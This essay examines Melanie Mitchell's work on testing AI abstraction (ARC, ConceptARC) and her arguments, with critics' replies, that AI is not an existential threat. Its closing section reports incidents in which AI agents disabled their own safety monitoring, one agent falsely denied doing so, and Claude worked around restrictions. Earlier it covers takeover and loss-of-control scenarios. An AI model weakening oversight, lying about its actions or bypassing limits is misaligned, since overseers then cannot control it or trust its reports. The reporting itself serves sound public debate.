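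The comparison with people has two weak points. About 19% of the human rules behind correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those people had used unintended or wrong rules, which is unlikely, the human figure would be about 26%, close to o3's. People also saw pictures, whereas the models saw arrays of numbers. People given arrays might look for numerical patterns too, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested this. The study shows that a humanlike score doesn't prove humanlike abstraction, but it leaves open how much worse the models would be on equal terms.

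Mitchell used the same study to illustrate the difference between performance (what a system does on a test) and competence (the ability the test is meant to reveal). A score can also understate competence. Because infants under about nine months didn't search for hidden objects, Jean Piaget thought they did not know that the objects still existed. Later psychologists suspected that the infants knew but could not remember or coordinate the search. Beger and colleagues found something similar when they gave the models pictures. With tools for running code, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. The models often couldn't even work out the size of the grid.

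Her last principle is to study errors and publish negative results. She cited research showing that GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was improbable text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent, as one might expect of a system that learned by predicting text. She also recalled that, as a graduate student, she and a colleague set out to confirm their adviser's hypothesis about genetic algorithms, found that it failed, and wrote a series of papers explaining why.

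### ARC since then

The first version of ARC now has little use left as a test, and its makers have released two successors, ARC-AGI-2 and the interactive ARC-AGI-3. Mitchell's group went back to the original puzzles and asked more about each. Her website lists two papers for NeurIPS 2026, the one that resulted from this work and the ConceptARC study.

In *PotARCin* (2026), Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested three American models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two Chinese ones (MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5) on 400 public ARC puzzles. Besides completing the usual grid, each model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The three American models completed 84–89% of the ordinary grids, but the five models passed all five further tests on only 21–58%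 of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that the group made by hand, they passed all five on 1–8%.

Some of this drop is expected, because anyone is more likely to fail at least once in five tests than in one. The researchers checked this on 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had fully passed. Five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, only about five percentage points more than the 20.2% for one kind of test repeated five times. The study also has no proper human baseline. The researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could complete its grid, but they did not measure how people would do on the other five tests. Without that measurement, we can't use the 1–8% to judge how far the models are from people.

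Two of Mitchell's co-authors also worked on a larger version of ConceptARC, with 1,600 new puzzles. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, found that the best of the open-weight models they tested gave the right grid 63% of the time, but no model got all ten test grids right on more than 24% of the puzzles. The researchers also looked inside the models, as Mitchell had urged, and found that puzzles requiring the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, had similar internal representations even when their rules were quite different. This suggests that the models form some general abstractions, though not mainly the ones ConceptARC was built around.

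### Understanding, jobs and mathematics

When Strogatz asked Mitchell on *The Joy of Why* what would count as evidence that a machine understands, she said that the word has too many meanings. A philosopher visiting the Santa Fe Institute had distinguished 25 kinds of understanding. A chatbot can write a lovely, coherent short story and then fail in odd ways when asked about it, so it understands along one dimension but not another. Deep understanding may simply be understanding along many dimensions. On this view, a model can understand to a greater or lesser degree, and further tests can show which kinds of understanding it has. In an interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, Mitchell also said that people need models of how the world works to cope with novelty, and that language models did not yet have that capacity.

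She made a similar point about work. She said AI researchers divide the world into tasks, a habit the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls "the tyranny of tasks", and then assume that a machine that can do the tasks can do the job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace radiologists within about five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists, although AI systems beat doctors on benchmarks for reading scans. Mitchell thinks this is because the real job is open-ended. The shortage shows that Hinton's forecast was wrong, but it doesn't show that her explanation is right, because regulation, legal liability or growing demand for scans could also keep radiologists in work.

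Strogatz expected machines to overtake people in pure mathematics soon. Mitchell asked whether that would mean machines were on their way to taking over everything, or whether it would be like Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which did not carry over to anything else. She leaned towards the second view. She said that even solving all of Erdős's problems would not mean that the average person had to fear for their job. Other sciences are full of badly defined questions that no proof can settle.

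They recorded this in July 2026. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, on 20 November. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, confirmed it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

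Most of the reasons Mitchell gave for distrusting a score don't apply here. Nobody had the answer, so it could not have been in the training data, and no questioner could have given it away as Clever Hans's questioners did. It also doesn't matter much whether Claude reasoned as a person would, since a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how it was found. Beger and colleagues accept that unhumanlike reasoning can be welcome in scientific discovery. Claude did not work alone, though. Alpöge, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

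The comparison with Deep Blue now looks weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and converses. Mitchell's narrower claim, that success in mathematics doesn't necessarily carry over to other work, is still open. In mathematics, a computer can check each step, so a model can try many approaches and learn which ones fail. Radiologists and biologists seldom get such clear feedback, and the proof doesn't show how well the same model would do without it.

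## Why does she doubt that AI is an existential threat, and what do critics reply?

Mitchell accepts that people could in principle build a machine as intelligent as themselves, and she told Harris in April 2021 that existential risk from AI was not impossible. But she argues that nothing we know about AI gives us reason to expect such a catastrophe in the foreseeable future. She had debated the question with Russell that February. He defended a motion that called the pursuit of "true AI" a great existential risk, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021).

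Her case, as she put it to Harris and then in Toronto in June 2023, runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is a tangle of abilities that depend on one another, and common sense about what people want is one of them.
2. A machine that surpassed people in every respect would therefore understand what they meant, and it would make no sense to give unchecked power to a machine that didn't.
3. Today's systems have no desires of their own, and machines as intelligent as people are a long way off.
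4. People may use AI to do great harm, but it gives them no special power to destroy humanity, and society has many layers of protection.
5. So AI research is not an existential threat in the foreseeable future, and saying that it is draws attention away from the harm AI already does.

### Intelligence without common sense

Warnings about superintelligence often include a story in which people ask a superintelligent machine to solve climate change, and it decides that the best way to cut carbon emissions is to kill everyone. This seemed "crazy" to Mitchell, because the machine would be cleverer than any human and yet not know that humans value their lives.

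The story relies on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Mitchell told Harris, "I just don't believe that at all." She had made a similar point against Russell. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* reports her argument that a machine unable to work out what we meant by incomplete instructions should not be called truly intelligent. That may be a good use of the word, but a system that didn't meet her definition could still do a lot of damage if it planned, persuaded and wrote software better than people.

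Critics mostly agree that a superintelligent machine would know what we meant, but they doubt that it would care. Karl von Wendt (2023), who already took the danger very seriously, wrote in the discussion of his article *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that "intelligence tells you what to do, not what to want." "Common sense" can cover both knowing that someone will drown in deep water and minding if they do. Mitchell's argument holds only if a machine that has the first kind also has the second.

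Harris suggested that sociopaths show someone can be intelligent without sharing other people's concerns. Mitchell answered that even sociopaths have emotions and grew up among other people, whereas machines are far from any biological intelligence. Her answer doesn't help her case much, since a machine even less like us than a sociopath has less reason to share our concerns.

In her better answer, Mitchell said that humans probably evolved big brains to deal with a complex social world, and that children learn by growing up in a culture. She would "wager" that no machine could reach human intelligence without living in that world, and that a machine living there would absorb values and goals. Russell wanted a superintelligent system to learn our values, but she thought he imagined it as strangely passive. She said people already teach values to active learners when they raise children.

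Harris pointed out that Hitler had parents too, and asked whether a superintelligent machine could turn out badly because people had raised it improperly. Mitchell said that this was possible but very distant. This is a large concession, because if an upbringing can go wrong, a machine may understand people well and still be dangerous, and its makers have to get its values right. Researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, say much the same.

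Harris also thought the climate story was too crude. He worried that a machine might find a subtle solution nobody had foreseen, much as King Midas got exactly what he asked for and turned his family to gold. Mitchell called this "a good counter-argument" and offered Bitcoin as an example. Its creators were brilliant, but she doubted they had foreseen how much environmental damage mining it would do. They had as much common sense as anyone, so common sense is evidently not enough to prevent such side effects. Mitchell instead concluded that machines with no real intelligence could already cause this kind of harm, as in stock-market flash crashes, and that giving them autonomy was "much more of a threat" than superintelligence.

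### How near are such machines?

Before the Toronto debate, Mitchell told Rudyard Griffiths in an interview published by The Hub that current AI systems "have no desires". She thought news reports had misled people about this. *The New York Times* had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block programs, and lied to the worker about why. She looked into it and found that GPT-4 couldn't hire anyone or even use the web. A human had typed everything in, and had also suggested using TaskRabbit, a service for hiring people to do odd jobs.

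Bengio told Griffiths that a machine doesn't need humanlike desires to be dangerous. Almost any goal gives it a reason to survive until it has achieved the goal, and to control its surroundings, perhaps by pleasing or fooling people. According to Video Highlight's summary of the debate recording, one speaker added that people can wrap a chatbot in another program that gives it goals. AI agents now work in much this way, with a language model using tools to pursue a goal somebody has set. Bengio's argument applies to these goals too, though Mitchell can still say that they are not the machine's own.

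Mitchell told the Toronto audience that people had predicted superintelligent machines in the 1950s and 1960s and had been wrong, and she thought people predicting them now were wrong too. Tegmark drew the opposite lesson from the field's record, telling Griffiths that only three years earlier most AI researchers had thought machines were decades away from mastering language. Past errors are a reason to doubt any forecast about AI, including Mitchell's view that superintelligent machines are far off, but they don't show whether the next forecast will be too early or too late.

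Bengio would be worried even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because the world had spent decades doing little about climate change. Other critics noted that the motion in Toronto set no date. They argued that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in a century, people would call it an existential threat today.

Mitchell told Harris that she might change her mind if a machine passed a strict version of the Turing test. In the test, a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Mitchell thought the usual five-minute version mainly showed how gullible people are. But Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who had bet about $20,000 on whether a machine would pass by 2029, had agreed on expert judges and hours of questioning. She said she would be very surprised if a machine passed their version, and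 that she would then be more inclined to credit it with some general intelligence.

In Toronto, she also asked for scientific evidence in place of speculation. She compared calls to halt AI research with calls to halt vaccines because of unfounded fears. Tegmark's argument about medicines weakens the comparison. A company has to persuade a regulator that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and he wanted AI companies to do the same. Also, a catastrophe that has never happened provides no past cases for testing a statistical model. If only a model tested that way counts as evidence, no reasoning could justify concern in advance.

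The other side lacks data too. According to von Wendt, Tegmark put the risk above 10%, LeCun compared it to the risk from an asteroid, and Mitchell would not give a number but thought it negligible. Von Wendt had at first listed 10–50% as Bengio's estimate of existential risk. A commenter, evidently Bengio, corrected him, saying that the figure was the chance of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety.

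### Bad actors

Mitchell told Griffiths that the only plausible way AI could lead to an existential catastrophe was if somebody used it to cause one deliberately, but she didn't believe that would happen either. In her opening statement, she said that terrorists could carry out a devastating attack with or without AI, since information about making weapons was already online. To destroy humanity, they would also have to get past all the protections that institutions and technologies provide. She had told Griffiths that complex systems are resilient as well as fragile.

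Bengio thought that once many people had access to machines smarter than themselves, some of them would almost certainly misuse them. Tegmark gave the example of a machine that could do a year's research in nine hours, and said somebody could tell it to invent a weapon that would kill everyone. Although the information is already online, AI might still add to the danger, because published instructions are of limited use to people who lack the skill to follow them, and a sufficiently capable AI system might supply that skill.

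Mitchell's trust in society's resilience also fits awkwardly with what she had told Harris two years earlier. When he asked whether society could adapt to AI in time, she said no, because it had already failed to adapt to disinformation on social media. She couldn't imagine laws keeping up with the technology, and described members of Congress "scratching their heads" over how it worked. By June 2023 she was "very optimistic" about governments' efforts to regulate AI. She did not contradict herself, since a society can handle social media badly and still be very hard to wipe out, but her argument depends partly on institutions that she had recently described as too slow.

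### Attention for present harms

In 2021 she told Harris about present dangers, including fake text, images and video, racial and gender bias, surveillance, and too much trust in unreliable systems. A report from a committee that included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, alarmed her because it suggested that autonomous weapons were nearly ready to deploy. In Toronto she argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from such problems, a point she repeated in her closing statement. She also said it could deprive people of the benefits of AI in science, health care and education. She had also told Griffiths that it was "great marketing" for a company to say its product could destroy humanity.

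Critics usually reply that any problem distracts from any other, and nobody tells people working on obesity to work on climate change instead. The distraction argument also depends on the point Mitchell had to prove, which is that extinction is very unlikely. If the chance is negligible, even a little attention is wasted, but if it is 10%, the subject deserves a great deal.

In practice the two concerns overlap. Mitchell told Harris that researchers should make AI more transparent and find ways to verify what it does, and she mentioned a proposal for an "FDA for algorithms", named after the US agency that approves medicines. She also expected that autonomous weapons would require treaties, as nuclear weapons had. Somebody worried about extinction could support all of this. The disagreement matters more when deciding whether to slow AI research. Tegmark had led a call for a pause, and Mitchell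 thought the evidence did not justify one.

### The vote in Toronto

Mitchell and LeCun both opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, but for quite different reasons. LeCun expected machines to become more intelligent than people, and told Griffiths that making them safe was "just another engineering problem", like making jet engines safe. He proposed building machines that could only pursue objectives people had given them, within fixed safety limits. He said they would have no wish to dominate, because that drive comes from the evolution of social species such as chimpanzees. If engineers couldn't make such machines safe, he said, they wouldn't build them.

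Mitchell's argument doesn't depend on solving this engineering problem, because she thought the machines were too far off and the fears about them were confused. Bengio's side replied to LeCun that by proposing a solution, he had admitted there was a problem. That reply doesn't apply to Mitchell, but she had to defend the stronger claim that there was nothing to solve for the foreseeable future. Von Wendt speculated that this difference helped Mitchell and LeCun's side, since her flat dismissal made LeCun look moderate by comparison.

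Before the debate, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said they were open to changing their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked for second votes by email. The first count was 61% to 39%, and the final one was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. A notice from Munk Debates (2023) says that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but many more may have done so, because switches in opposite directions cancel out in a net swing.

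This result is very weak evidence of who was right. Von Wendt noted that it was unknown how many people had answered the email, so the change could be chance. The motion also didn't specify a probability, so two people who both put the risk at 1% could have voted on opposite sides. Familiar-sounding arguments also have an advantage in a debate. Von Wendt thought the audience had easily accepted that people always fear new technology, while the case for the motion was harder to follow. He admitted he was heavily biased, and one of his readers thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points.

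According to the show notes for her September 2023 interview on Machine Learning Street Talk, Mitchell argued that intelligence is tied to physical experience and evolution, and that trying to extract a "pure" form of it may not work. She had used the same premise against superintelligence in the Toronto debate. In a separate episode of the show about that debate, Tim Scarfe and David Foster found the panellists' arguments largely speculative. They particularly objected that Tegmark had not given a credible account of how AI would lead to extinction.

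### Agents that got round their limits

In one of Tegmark's scenarios, people eventually lose control of their own future without any rebellion by machines. Companies that let AI make their decisions outcompete those that don't, and armies and governments face the same pressure. When Griffiths put a similar scenario to Mitchell, she said she saw no evidence for it, because humans were such a big part of what AI did.

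By March 2026 she was more worried about people giving up control, though she did not call it an existential risk. She told Riley that Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, had foreseen much of what was now happening. In the 1960s and 1970s he worried that people would treat computers as human, trust them too much, let computers think for them and hand over control in harmful ways. She considered all these worries "still live today". She also recalled that the US military had funded most American AI research before the current boom, and that researchers had feared their work would end up in autonomous weapons, a fear that had recently returned.

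Mitchell was frustrated that prominent people described AI systems as sentient, "devious" and "scheming", and that politicians were partly believing them and making policy accordingly. She objects to explaining the systems' bad behaviour by humanlike motives, but she doesn't deny that it happens. In July 2025 she told her newsletter's readers that her last column for *Science* was about why chatbots "are misbehaving in all kinds of ways".

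By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). A few days later it described two more, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both, agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. The same month, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

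Mitchell's supporters can point out that these incidents required neither malice nor superintelligence. OpenAI said that its two cases might be "benign" over-persistence, and Anthropic said that its own had minimal impact. The incidents also fit her 2021 remark to Harris that the nearer danger was giving autonomy to machines that were not superintelligent, and her warning about misplaced trust looks sound too.

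Her critics can point out that Bengio had predicted something like this. He argued that a system with almost any goal would have reasons to resist control, and here agents with ordinary tasks bypassed restrictions and weakened the monitoring. OpenAI also said it had no satisfying explanation. These agents could act on real websites, so Mitchell's point that GPT-4 could do nothing without a human at the keyboard no longer applies.

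The incidents are hardest to reconcile with her claim that an intelligent machine would understand what people want. If the agents misunderstood their instructions, a very capable system can lack the common sense she expected to come with intelligence. If they understood and carried on anyway, understanding what people want doesn't ensure that a system will act accordingly. She could answer that these systems are not truly intelligent, but then her reassurance would apply only to future machines and not to the systems people are already giving autonomy.
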